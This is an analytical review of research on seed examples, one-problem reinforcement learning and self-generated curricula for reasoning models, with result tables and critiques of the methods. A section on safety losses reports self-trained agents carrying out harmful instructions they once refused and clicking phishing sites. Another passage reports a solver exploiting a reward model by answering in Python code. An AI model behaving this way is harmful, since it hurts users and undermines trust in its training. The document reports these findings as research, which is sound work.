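Two models of the same size can respond very differently to the same training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, for example, a player could answer (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Each model learned from its own attempts through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a bonus of 0.1 for the right format. Both started with similarly low scores, but after 250 updates Qwen solved about 60 percent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 percent.

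Gandhi and colleagues used another language model to count four habits in the solutions: checking a result, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Untrained Qwen showed all four more often than untrained Llama. On its own, this is only a correlation, because the models also differ in training data and much else.

To test whether the habits mattered, the researchers gave the models seed solutions that used those habits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, wrote solutions to Countdown puzzles in five styles, with instructions that allowed some habits and forbade the rest. One style used only backtracking, three combined backtracking with one other habit, and the last used all four. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 1,000 solutions in one style, then ran the same reinforcement learning as before without using the seeds again.

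With these seeds, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's original performance. One control set had empty reasoning, and another had placeholder tokens in place of reasoning, matching the length of the solutions with all four habits. With either set, Llama finished at 30 to 35 percent, about the same as without seeds, so practice with the format or with longer answers does not explain the improvement. Training on empty reasoning even harmed Qwen, which stopped using the habits it had started with.

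Another seed set showed all four habits but contained only solutions with wrong answers. Llama did as well after training on these as after training on solutions with correct answers.

This result probably depends on the exact checker in the later rounds. The seeds only had to make a useful kind of attempt common, and the reward then selected the attempts that succeeded. A loop that relies on a majority vote has no such correction, so wrong seeds might do lasting damage. A failed Countdown solution can also contain plenty of sound arithmetic and sensible checks. The experiment therefore shows that seeds can work when their final answers are wrong, but not that they would work if their reasoning were nonsense.

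Whether Llama kept a habit in later rounds depended on which other habits the seed examples included. When the seeds included all four habits, Llama came to backtrack and check its work more often, but set subgoals and reasoned backward less. When the seeds paired backtracking with only subgoals or only backward reasoning, Llama kept using the habit paired with backtracking.

Every style included backtracking, so it is unclear whether checking or subgoals would have been enough without it. Gandhi and colleagues also expect the useful habits to differ between tasks, and Countdown suits trial and error unusually well.

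Llama could also learn the habits from mathematical web text instead of Countdown puzzles. It trained on 8.3 million tokens of this text, which another model had rewritten as questions, thoughts and answers. One version came from documents that showed the four habits, and a control version came from documents that mostly lacked them. After the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, Llama reached about Qwen's level with the first version but improved little with the control. The two sets of documents may have differed in other ways, but the result agrees with the one from the hand-designed seeds.

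### The same questions with solutions from different writers

Zhong and colleagues' method starts from 1,000 medical questions with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. They also tested solutions from other models, keeping the questions the same and using only solutions with the right answer. They compared DeepSeek-R1, the smaller reasoning model QwQ-32B, a much weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the three-billion-parameter model that was going to train on the solutions. That last model wrote its seed solutions after seeing three examples by DeepSeek-R1.

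The table gives percent accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The third column shows accuracy after one round of training on all the correct solutions from ten attempts per question. The fourth column includes the researchers' own improvements, which rescue some failed attempts and discard repetitive solutions.

| Writer of the seed solutions | After the seeds alone | One round, all correct solutions | One round, full method |
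|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.0 | 55.2 | 55.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 50.0 | 54.8 | 55.7 |
| Weaker 1.5B model | 42.5 | 47.2 | 48.0 |
| The model itself | 48.7 | 49.8 | 50.2 |

With the weaker model's solutions as seeds, the learner was 6.5 points behind at the start and 7.7 points behind after one round of the full method. The loop did not make up for the poor seeds, though one round is a short test and the seeds also served as anchor examples.

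Training on the model's own solutions gave almost the same starting accuracy as training on DeepSeek-R1's, but the full method then added only 1.5 points, compared with 6.7 with DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Even with the weaker model's solutions, it added 5.5. Accuracy after the first training step therefore poorly predicted how much the full method would add. Perhaps a model trained on its own solutions keeps producing similar ones, leaving little new to learn from in the next round. Xu and colleagues similarly found that training on a larger model's solutions helped with very hard problems, while self-training hardly helped.

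With 1,273 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and Zhong and colleagues give one score per combination. The difference between final scores of 55.7 and 50.2 is probably real, but the differences between DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B as teachers may not be. After a round of the full method, switching from DeepSeek-R1 to QwQ-32B changed accuracy by +1.3 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter learner, 0.0 for the 3-billion one and −0.4 for the 7-billion one. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a small learner does better with the smaller teacher, QwQ-32B, and a large learner with the larger one, but noise could easily produce this pattern.

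The questions were the same and all the answers were right, so the differences in the table must come from the text of the solutions. The cause could be their length, their reasoning habits, how fully they explain each step, or mistakes that didn't affect the answer, which are probably more common in the weaker model's solutions. Nobody varied these features one at a time.

### DeepSeek-R1 with and without curated examples

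*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported two ways of training a much larger model. R1-Zero was trained from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base without any worked solutions. It was prompted to give its reasoning and then an answer, and was rewarded for correct answers and correct formatting. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, but its solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

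For R1, the company fine-tuned the same base model on thousands of curated examples with a conversational style of reasoning before starting reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the model's reasoning, these examples included human-filtered and human-corrected solutions from R1-Zero, which had started reinforcement learning without a curated seed set.

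| Test | R1-Zero, finished | Curated examples only | Curated examples, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| User preference (ArenaHard) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 |

Almost all of the improvement in following instructions came from the curated examples, and it remained after reinforcement learning. Most of the gain in user preference also remained. One would expect these changes from examples chosen for their style.

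On AIME, the curated examples raised accuracy from the base model's 15.6 percent to 59.0 percent. DeepSeek-AI compares the 59.0 with R1-Zero's 77.9, describes the drop as a partial loss of reasoning ability, and attributes it to the small number of curated examples. But R1-Zero had already finished its reinforcement learning, and the model in the middle column had not begun any. Reinforcement learning then brought that model within 3.9 points of R1-Zero, a gap of about one problem on a 30-problem test. On the Chinese olympiad, the gap was still 14 points, and the final version of R1, after two more stages of training, scored 78.8, compared with R1-Zero's 88.1.

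These two runs can't show whether the curated start traded some mathematical ability for readability, because they also differed in their reinforcement learning. R1's included an extra reward for staying in one language, which DeepSeek-AI found slightly lowered performance. *Thoughtology* also notes that the data for that stage are not public. Running the same reinforcement learning from both starts would isolate the effect of the curated start.

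DeepSeek-AI left worked solutions out of R1-Zero because it suspected that human solutions restrict what a model tries. Such solutions often omit the reflection and checking that Gandhi and colleagues found useful. R1-Zero still had examples from its base model's pretraining text, though nobody had selected them to teach reasoning. DeepSeek-AI writes that this text contained a substantial amount of reasoning, and that some of the web pages held answers by OpenAI's models.

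### Training on a single problem

The smallest possible seed set is one example. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single mathematics problem with its final answer but no worked solution. In each step, the model attempted the problem 1,024 times, a program checked its answers against the correct one, and training made the successful attempts more likely.

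One of these problems concerns the pressure of wind on a sail. Training on it alone raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.0 to 74.0 percent, compared with 75.2 percent after training on a set of 1,209 problems that included it. The table shows some of the 14 problems that Wang and colleagues tried one at a time. The last column covers only the number theory questions in the test.

| Training problem | MATH-500 | Number theory part |
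|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 24.2 |
| Geometry | 74.4 | 83.9 |
| Wind pressure (algebra) | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| Precalculus | 71.8 | 82.3 |
| Number theory, best of four | 70.6 | 77.4 |
| Number theory, weakest of four | 64.0 | 66.1 |
| Geometry, with a wrong answer key | 54.0 | 53.2 |
| Probability, too hard for the model | 45.0 | 40.3 |
| All 1,209 problems | 75.2 | 85.5 |

Scores ranged from 45.0 to 74.4 percent depending on the seed problem. Without the two problems on which the model almost never earned a reward, the range was 64.0 to 74.4, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. These figures are only a rough measure of seed sensitivity, because the researchers did not choose the problems at random and the table has one run for each. They also saved the model every 20 steps and reported the best test score from each run, which inflates all the results. With 500 test questions, sampling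 error alone is about two points.

Matching the seed problem's subject to the test questions gave no advantage. The four number theory problems led to an average of 68 percent on number theory questions, compared with 74 percent for the eight usable problems from other subjects. Those four also gave lower scores on the test as a whole, so they may have been weaker seeds overall. Training on a single mathematics problem also helped a little with school science questions. The geometry problem raised accuracy on the easier of two science tests from 48.0 to 55.8 percent, while training on all 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2 percent.

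Difficulty matters partly because of how the algorithm turns rewards into training. It compares each attempt with others on the same problem and weights it by its advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here *r* is the reward, one or zero, and *G* = 8 is the number of attempts in a group. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. When each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a group has mixed results with probability 1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸. Before training, the model gave the answer in the key to the wind problem in 6.3 percent of its attempts, so about 41 percent of groups were mixed.

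The model could usually solve the wind problem up to the last step, finding the cube root of 2,048. Wang and colleagues tried training on that step alone, but it helped less than the full problem. At the checkpoint with the best average over six tests, the step alone gave 65.4 percent on MATH-500 and an average of 30.0, compared with 72.8 and 35.0 for the full problem. The researchers suggest that the full problem gives the model more room to vary its reasoning, but the shorter version also differs in length, difficulty and the kind of reasoning required, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

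The model kept learning long after it had mastered its one training problem. Accuracy on the wind problem and on the geometry problem approached 100 percent within 100 steps, yet with the geometry problem the six-test average rose by another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. The training objective included an extra term that encouraged varied output, so the model still made occasional mistakes that provided a training signal. By step 1,860, its solutions to the wind problem mixed the correct calculation with multilingual gibberish, while its solutions to test problems remained readable. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the mastered problem penalises any new way of reasoning that breaks a known answer, which would make the problem more an anchor example than a lesson in mathematics.

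### What the model already had

A single problem about wind can hardly contain the knowledge needed to solve hundreds of others, so training on it may not count as learning. It may only bring out abilities the model gained in pretraining. Wang and colleagues largely accept this view, and several of their controls support it.

Much of the improvement came from better formatting. The untrained model put its final answer in the required box in about 60 percent of its MATH-500 solutions, and up to about 40 percent of its solutions ended in repetition. When the researchers rewarded the model for producing any answer that the program could read, right or wrong, accuracy rose from 36.0 to 65.4 percent. This gain was 80 percent as large as the gain from rewarding correct answers to the wind problem, and two thirds as large on the average of all six tests. Training on the weakest usable problems gave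 an accuracy of about 64 percent, no better than the format reward.

A second model judged the solutions without regard to the box and found almost the same accuracy, 35.8 percent before training and 70.6 percent after 60 steps, so the model had not just been forgetting to box correct answers. More likely, training stopped the repetition and let the model finish its solutions. The next 1,800 steps added about four points.

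The first part of the gain came even without a reward. Training for 20 steps with only the term that encourages varied output raised the score to 63.4 percent. When this training went on longer, the output became random and accuracy fell to zero.

The wind problem also helped without any training. When Wang and colleagues put it in the prompt of the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, along with a solution that the model had written, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 51.0 to 75.4 percent. Reinforcement learning on the same problem raised it to 79.2 percent, while prompting with four standard examples from Qwen's developers raised it to only 59.2 percent. The model evidently had most of the ability already, and the right example in the prompt was enough to bring it out.

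Results on other models suggest this depends on pretraining. The table gives average scores on the six mathematics tests. The last column shows how much of the full set's gain the wind problem produced on its own.

| Model | Before | Wind problem | All 1,209 problems | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 | 87% |
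| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 22.0 | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 49.1 | 59% |

Training on one problem worked nearly as well as training on the full set only for the two base models that specialise in mathematics. Neither helped Llama much, and its training was unstable, with scores usually falling before step 200. Wang and colleagues had ranked the problems by how much the smallest Qwen mathematics model's accuracy on them varied during training, so the wind problem may also be a poor choice for the other models. Using more problems helped where one was not enough. With 16 problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 21.0, almost the same as with the full set.

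Training on the wind problem beat rewarding format alone by 7.4 points on MATH-500 and by 5.8 on the six-test average. The extra gain could come from new ability or from better use of old ability, and comparing the trained and base models over many attempts helps to tell which. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Yue and colleagues in which models trained with reinforcement learning gradually fell behind their base models as the number of attempts grew. Strozzi's trained models also fell behind at 64 attempts. Both results favour the second explanation, though neither comes from training on a single problem.

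### Wrong answers in the seeds and in the checker

Gandhi and colleagues found that seed solutions with wrong answers did no harm, while the geometry problem with a wrong answer key gave one of the worst results in the one-problem experiment by Wang and colleagues. The findings are compatible because Wang and colleagues used the wrong answer to check the model's answers. In Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown experiment, the wrong answers appeared only in the solutions that started the loop, and an exact checker judged everything afterwards.

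Wang and colleagues tested this by changing the key for the wind problem. The original key, 12.8, is slightly off, since the cube root of 2,048 is about 12.7. Correcting it made little difference to accuracy on MATH-500, which was 73.4 percent with the corrected key and 74.8 percent with the original. Accuracy reached only 57.0 percent when the key was 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gave, and 64.4 percent when the key was a huge number that the model never gave. No attempt could earn the reward for the huge number, so the model was in effect training only on the term for varied output. A key set to a wrong answer that the model sometimes gives is more harmful because training then reinforces the reasoning that leads to the mistake.

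A model can still learn from a larger set when many of its answer keys are wrong. With random errors in 60 percent of the 1,209 keys, accuracy fell only from 73.6 to 71.8 percent. With errors in 90 percent, it fell to 67.8 percent, below the 72.8 percent reached by training on the wind problem alone, even though about 120 of the problems still had correct keys.

### Which properties have been isolated

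Reasoning habits have the strongest experimental support among the properties that seed examples pass on to later rounds. Gandhi and colleagues changed the habits in the seeds, controlled for length and format, and got a similar result by changing the pretraining text, though they tested only small models on one game. They also tested the correctness of the seeds' final answers separately, and it made no visible difference to Llama when later training used an exact checker.

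Format also contributes to improvement, since rewarding it alone produced large gains. How much it matters depends on what the model lacks. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B often failed to finish its answers, so fixing that helped greatly. But seeds that supplied only the format did nothing for Llama on Countdown. In DeepSeek-R1, the lasting change in style followed the curated examples, but DeepSeek did not vary style separately from content.

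The experiments establish only that a problem's difficulty must allow the model to sometimes earn a reward. Among usable problems, difficulty varied together with length and the kind of reasoning required, so its separate effect is unknown. The evidence on subject is even weaker, because nobody matched problems from different subjects on their other properties.

Counting words that suggest reflection can also mislead. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on one problem, the words "rethink", "recheck" and "recalculate" became more common as it improved. When it trained on all 1,209 problems, they became slightly rarer, but it scored about as well. Late in training on Countdown, Qwen stopped writing that it was checking its work and just tried combinations until it found the answer. A seed set full of such words may therefore demonstrate a useful habit, or only contain the vocabulary that often accompanies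 it.

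## How much human data a self-generated curriculum needs

In a self-generated curriculum, a proposer writes the training problems, so what the solver practices depends on the proposer's prompt, reward and earlier training. Human-written problems keep the subject fixed even if the model's answers go wrong. Most systems reward the proposer mainly for difficulty, which is not enough to keep the questions useful. Researchers have tried to correct this with human material, including example questions, ordinary web documents and hard problems without solutions.

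### What the proposer's reward measures

R-Zero, a system that Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts with a language model and no training questions. One copy of the model acts as the proposer and another as the solver, and they train in turns. The solver answers each new question several times, and *p* is the share of its answers that match the most common one. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, write the proposer's reward as

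$$1-2\left|p-\tfrac12\right|-\lambda\times\text{repetition penalty}$$

Without the penalty, a question scores 0.2 when *p* is 0.1 or 0.9, and 1 when *p* is 0.5. The most common answer also becomes the pseudo-label the solver trains on.

The reward doesn't depend on a question's subject or on whether the solver's answers are correct. Suppose the solver answers a question ten times, writing "12" five times and five other answers once each. The proposer earns the full reward whether the right answer is 12 or a number the solver never wrote. It would earn just as much for a question with no answer, or for one about tax law instead of geometry. A *p* of 0.9 can mean that the solver reliably gets a question right or that it keeps making the same mistake. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) makes a similar criticism of a version that asks questions about images, arguing that the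 reward measures only the solver's uncertainty, which is a poor guide to whether a question teaches it to use tools.

The repetition penalty is based on wording. The program groups the questions in a batch by the word sequences they share, and each question loses its group's share of the batch times a weight λ, which *Learning What to Practice* gives as 1. In a batch of 512, a question with 63 near-copies therefore loses 0.125. If the solver is evenly split on it, the question still earns 0.875, over four times as much as an original question with a *p* of 0.9.

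Absolute Zero, the code-based system by Zhao and colleagues, uses the reward of 1 − *s* described earlier. A Python interpreter supplies the answers, so *s* is the true success rate, but the reward still does not depend on whether a program is worth understanding.

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, have the proposer write questions about web documents and take the answers from the text. Their reward uses the variance of the solver's results, which is *s*(1 − *s*) when each answer is either right or wrong:

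$$\exp\left(-\frac{(s(1-s)-0.25)^2}{0.02}\right)$$

The table compares the three rewards, leaving out penalties. The first column gives the share of answers that agree for R-Zero, and the share that are right for the other two.

| Share | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

Liu, Jin and colleagues tried each reward in their own system with Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model. The average over eleven tests was 40.7 with Absolute Zero's reward, 43.6 with R-Zero's and 44.9 with their own. They argue that 1 − *s* equates difficulty with value for learning. The 1.3-point difference between R-Zero's reward and theirs may be noise, because the two rewards have nearly the same shape and each has only one reported score.

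Another approach is to use more solvers. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) also rewards the proposer when several variants of the solver disagree. This could expose a question that one variant gets confidently wrong, but not a mistake that all of them share.

### How the questions degenerate

Yu, Liang and colleagues tracked R-Zero's questions during training. A measure of variety, based on distinct pairs of neighbouring words, fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It then rose, but only as the questions became extremely long, and longer texts contain more distinct pairs. The questions also became harder for the untrained model to answer, and the researchers attribute the added difficulty to length rather than to deeper reasoning.

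Repetition can also increase while the repetition penalty falls. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, ran R-Zero for five rounds and had GPT-4o judge whether each new question was equivalent to any of the three most similar earlier ones. The share of repeats rose from 71 to 84 percent. The penalty did not catch them because it compares questions only within a batch, so the proposer can return to questions from earlier rounds without being penalized. It also compares only wording, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits and one about cars and wheels count as different even if the same equations solve both.

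With Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Zero's average on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6 before training to a peak of 49.1 after three rounds, then fell to 42.9 after five. The eight-billion-parameter model lost less, falling from a peak of 54.7 to 53.1. Liu, Jin and colleagues also cite a drop in pseudo-label accuracy from 79 to 63 percent over R-Zero's rounds. The proposer targets questions on which the solver's answers are split, and the solver's vote is least reliable on those questions.

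Li and colleagues reduced the repetition without any human examples. A separate coding model translates each question into a short program with neutral variable names, so that two puzzles with the same solution method produce similar programs. Training then penalizes the proposer for questions similar to others in the current batch or to any from earlier rounds. Old questions also make up 30 percent of the solver's training data, to prevent forgetting.

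With these changes, the share of repeats fell from 59 to 53 percent over the rounds. Mathematics scores rose in every round, reaching 52.6 for the smaller model and 56.5 for the larger one. Removing the memory of earlier rounds lowered the smaller model's score by 3.0 points, and removing the comparison of programs lowered it by 2.1. At least part of the decline therefore came from a badly designed penalty rather than a lack of human data. However, more than half the questions were still repeats, and the comparison works only for problems that a program can express. It also makes new questions differ from old ones without directing them towards any particular subject.

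Outside mathematics, a proposer can make tasks difficult in other ways. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, had a three-billion-parameter Llama model write instructions and carry them out. A separate reward model scored the responses, and the proposer received a higher reward when the scores were low. One of its instructions after 500 rounds was a sensible question about Montessori classrooms, but one after 1,000 rounds was a request for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres with the air from a single scuba tank.

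Some of Kuba and colleagues' runs ended in nonsense. In others, the solver answered most requests with Python code because the reward model scored it highly. To prevent this, they added a score from a frozen copy of the original model for clear instructions and helpful responses. The final model won 40.6 percent of comparisons with the original, and a model trained on an existing set of instructions won 40.9 percent. The method is "data-free" only in that it needs no existing instructions. Reward models usually learn from human preference judgements, so the loop still depends on human data that a count of its training examples would not include.

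### Safety losses after self-training

A curriculum can also damage behaviour that it doesn't train. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) sent harmful requests to four Absolute Zero models, two general and two specialised in code, and to the models they started from. All four gave fewer safe responses after self-training. The researchers also trained two seven-billion-parameter models themselves for 200 steps, testing them every ten, and found that safety declined gradually.

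The self-written tasks contained nothing openly harmful, so filtering them for dangerous content would not have prevented the decline. A computer-use agent that built its curriculum around its own failures changed similarly. After self-training, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

Shao and colleagues tried to repair one of the models with a short round of safety training. This raised its share of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original level. The percentages are consistent with a test of 400 requests, the size of one of their benchmarks. On a test that size, the gain would be 13 more safe responses.

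Safety fell after training, but a before-and-after comparison doesn't show that self-written tasks caused the drop. Training on human-written programming problems for the same number of steps might weaken refusals just as much. A useful test would compare training on the two kinds of problem and also try mixing examples of safe refusals into the loop. Examples of good mathematics questions would probably not help, since they contain nothing about refusing.

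### A few thousand human questions

R-Few, the system that Yu, Liang and colleagues designed, adds human questions to R-Zero. The questions come from WebInstruct, a collection of about 232,000 questions and answers from the web. The researchers drew either 1 percent of it at random (about 2,300 items) or 5 percent (about 11,600). Each round works as follows:

1. The program puts between zero and five human examples, chosen at random, into the proposer's prompt. With zero examples, the proposer works as in R-Zero.
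2. The proposer writes a new question. The prompt asks for one that fewer than 30 percent of college students could answer, and encourages the model to go beyond the examples.
3. The solver attempts each question eight times. The proposer earns the same reward as in R-Zero.
4. The program combines the new questions with the human ones and keeps those with a success rate between 0.3 and 0.7. With eight attempts, that means three, four or five successes.
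5. The solver trains on the questions that remain, with extra weight on the human ones.

The paper also calls the limits in step 4 quantiles, which would instead keep the middle 40 percent of questions, however hard they are. The solver's reward in step 5 is

$$w(q)\,\mathbb 1[a=\tilde y]+2\,w_{\text{hum}}(q)\,\mathbb 1[(q,a)\in D_H]$$

where *a* is the solver's answer, *ỹ* is the pseudo-label and *D*<sub>H</sub> is the set of human questions with their answers. The two *w* terms are weights that vary by question. Matching a human answer therefore earns a bonus that no self-written question can provide.

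In each of ten rounds, the proposer trains for five steps and the solver for ten. Before the first round, the proposer also gets a short warm-up on the required format, because the untrained model had trouble following long prompts.

The table gives average scores on nine tests, five in mathematics and four in general reasoning. The last row shows General-Reasoner, a model that Ma and colleagues trained on all of WebInstruct.

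| Method | Human questions | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | about 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | about 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | about 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With the larger model, R-Few using 5 percent of the data scored slightly higher than training on all of it, but with the smaller model, training on all the data scored 3.6 points higher. Yu, Liang and colleagues suggest that a larger model makes better use of human examples and writes better questions. R-Few's questions also stayed steady in length and variety, while R-Zero's did not.

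The researchers tested three parts of the system by removing them one at a time from the 8B version with 5 percent of the data.

| Version | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 71.0 | 38.9 |
| Proposer never trains | 68.0 | 37.4 |
| No warm-up for the proposer | 69.1 | 37.9 |
| No selection by difficulty | 69.1 | 38.1 |

According to the paper's text, leaving the proposer untrained lowered the scores by 1.9 and 1.0 points, but the reported scores show drops of 3.0 and 1.5. The smaller figures match the row without the warm-up. With an untrained proposer, R-Few scored only 0.4 points above R-Zero in mathematics and 1.1 points above in general reasoning, even though it still had all the human questions.

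Human questions can also steer the curriculum towards a subject. Yu, Liang and colleagues drew the questions from one subject at a time and tested the resulting models on each subject in MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style test. Questions from a subject tended to help most with that subject, and mathematics questions helped across the widest range of subjects. Mathematics and physics were also strongly linked, as were business and economics.

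By contrast, when Wang and colleagues trained on a single problem, matching its subject to the test gave no advantage. A large set of problems covers many more of a subject's facts and methods than one problem can. R-Few puts the human questions in the proposer's prompt and also trains the solver on them directly, so the steering could come from either use.

### What the two doses can show

R-Few's results don't show how much human data is enough. Each model was tested with only two amounts, which is too few to show where the benefit levels off. Neither amount was below 1 percent, so the experiments could not show whether 200 questions work as well as 2,300. On the 8B model, the first 2,300 questions came with a gain of 1.4 points over R-Zero, and another 9,300 added 1.6. On the 4B model, the gains were 1.7 and 0.8.

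Yu, Liang and colleagues also don't report repeating the experiment with a different draw of anchor examples, so R-Few's sensitivity to the choice of examples is unknown. Random draws of thousands of questions from one collection are probably very similar. Draws of 20 or 50 would differ more, so an experiment with smaller sets would need several draws at each size.

These gains are probably not much larger than the noise. Yu, Liang and colleagues and Liu, Jin and colleagues both ran R-Zero on the same 4B model. On the nine tests both groups used, the first group's average was 48.2 and the second's was 46.6. That 1.6-point gap is about as large as the gain from adding the first human questions. On the 8B model, however, both groups got 53.7.

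R-Few's 0.7-point lead over full data depends on one test, a set of competition problems called AMC, where R-Few scored 72.3 and General-Reasoner 64.8. Without AMC, R-Few averages 54.8 and General-Reasoner 54.9. Roughly equal performance with a twentieth of the human questions would still be a useful result. But the two models also differ in training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the amount of data.

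The experiments also don't include a solver trained on the same 2,300 or 11,600 human questions without a proposer. Wang and colleagues found that, for some Qwen models, training on one problem gave most of the benefit of training on 1,209, so a few thousand human questions might account for much of R-Few's result by themselves. No experiment removed the anchor examples from the prompt while keeping them in the solver's training. R-Zero can't substitute for this test because it also lacks the warm-up and uses different rules for selecting questions.

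The paper leaves unclear what reward the proposer received. It describes an extra term that encourages the proposer to keep new questions close to the human ones, but neither the reward formula nor the step-by-step algorithm includes this term. If the runs used it, the human questions influenced the curriculum in a third way, and a replication that followed the printed formula would leave the term out.

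### How to show seeds to a proposer

The same seed examples can have different effects depending on how the prompt presents them. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods by generating 1,000 instructions with each, using 175 seed instructions from the earlier Self-Instruct project. It measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a set contains. For 1,000 instructions, the score ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 1,000 if they are all completely unrelated.

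| Source of the instructions | Vendi score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no seeds | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4, no seeds | 12.0 |
| The 175 seeds themselves | 20.0 |
| Prompting that draws on the whole seed set | 29.1 |

Without seeds, the models differed in what they wrote about. The two in the table produced the most variety, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2 scored lower. All four ways of using seeds moved the new instructions closer to the human ones, and most also made them more varied than those written without seeds. Putting a few seeds in the prompt as examples, or developing one seed at a time, gave about the same variety as the seed set itself. Giving only a topic produced a level of variety between that of these two methods and that of drawing on the whole set.

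R-Few's prompt resembles the method that shows a few examples, but it picks new ones each time. Drawing on the whole set might therefore produce a wider curriculum from the same human data. But the comparison has two weaknesses. A set of 1,000 instructions has more room for variety than a set of 175, so the scores of 29.1 and 20.0 are not directly comparable. Yu, Mou and colleagues also measured only the instructions and did not train a solver on them. R-Zero's long questions showed that a variety score can rise while the questions get worse.

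### Documents instead of questions

SPICE uses human text without needing anyone to write questions or answers. The proposer reads a passage from one of 20,000 web documents, writes a question about it and takes the answer from the passage. The solver sees only the question, not the passage. Because the answer comes from the document, the solver's vote no longer determines which answer counts as correct.

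The questions grew harder in a more useful way than R-Zero's. From a passage about the solar system, an early version of the proposer generated a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. A later version generated a problem about an alien planet whose moon exactly covers its star during an eclipse. The task was to find the distance to the star from the star's size and the moon's size and distance. This requires setting up a ratio, but the passage still supplies the correct distance.

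On the 4B model, SPICE averaged 51.4 on the nine tests in the R-Few comparison, above R-Few's 50.7 with 11,600 human questions. On the 8B model, SPICE averaged 55.4, between R-Few's scores with its two amounts of human data. Yu, Liang and colleagues took the SPICE scores from the original paper instead of rerunning the system, and the 0.7-point lead is smaller than the gap between the R-Zero results the two groups reported, so it is safer to conclude that the two kinds of human material worked about equally well.

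Removing the documents from SPICE lowered the 4B model's average score across eleven tests from 43.9 to 40.7. The choice of documents also affected what the model learned.

| Documents | Mathematics | General reasoning | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web text | 44.4 | 37.0 | 41.7 |
| Mathematical web text | 53.4 | 29.8 | 43.2 |
| Both | 50.6 | 35.0 | 44.9 |

Switching from general to mathematical text raised mathematics scores by 9.0 points and lowered general reasoning scores by 7.2. These changes are much larger than the differences between R-Few's two amounts of human data, so the kind of human data may matter more than a fivefold change in its amount.

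SPICE uses far more human text in total than a set of 2,300 short questions. Its passages of up to 5,992 tokens from 20,000 documents could contain almost 120 million tokens. But this text already exists, and using it takes no further work from experts. Counting only the examples that experts must write therefore helps estimate cost but understates how much human information SPICE uses. Documents can also contain errors, which the solver then trains on.

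### Unsolved problems as anchors

Human material can also set the purpose of a proposer's questions. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) started with 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. Most came from existing mathematics problems that other researchers had translated into Lean automatically. The loop needed no human proofs of the statements.

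For each statement that the solver has not yet proved, the proposer writes a simpler, related one. The solver tries to prove both, eight times each, and Lean checks the results. A third copy of the model, the guide, scores how relevant and how clearly stated the new problem is. The proposer's reward is

$$R=R_{\text{solve}}\times R_{\text{guide}}$$

where *R*<sub>solve</sub> is one minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver never succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30 percent in the batch. Because the program multiplies the two scores, a difficult but irrelevant problem earns little.

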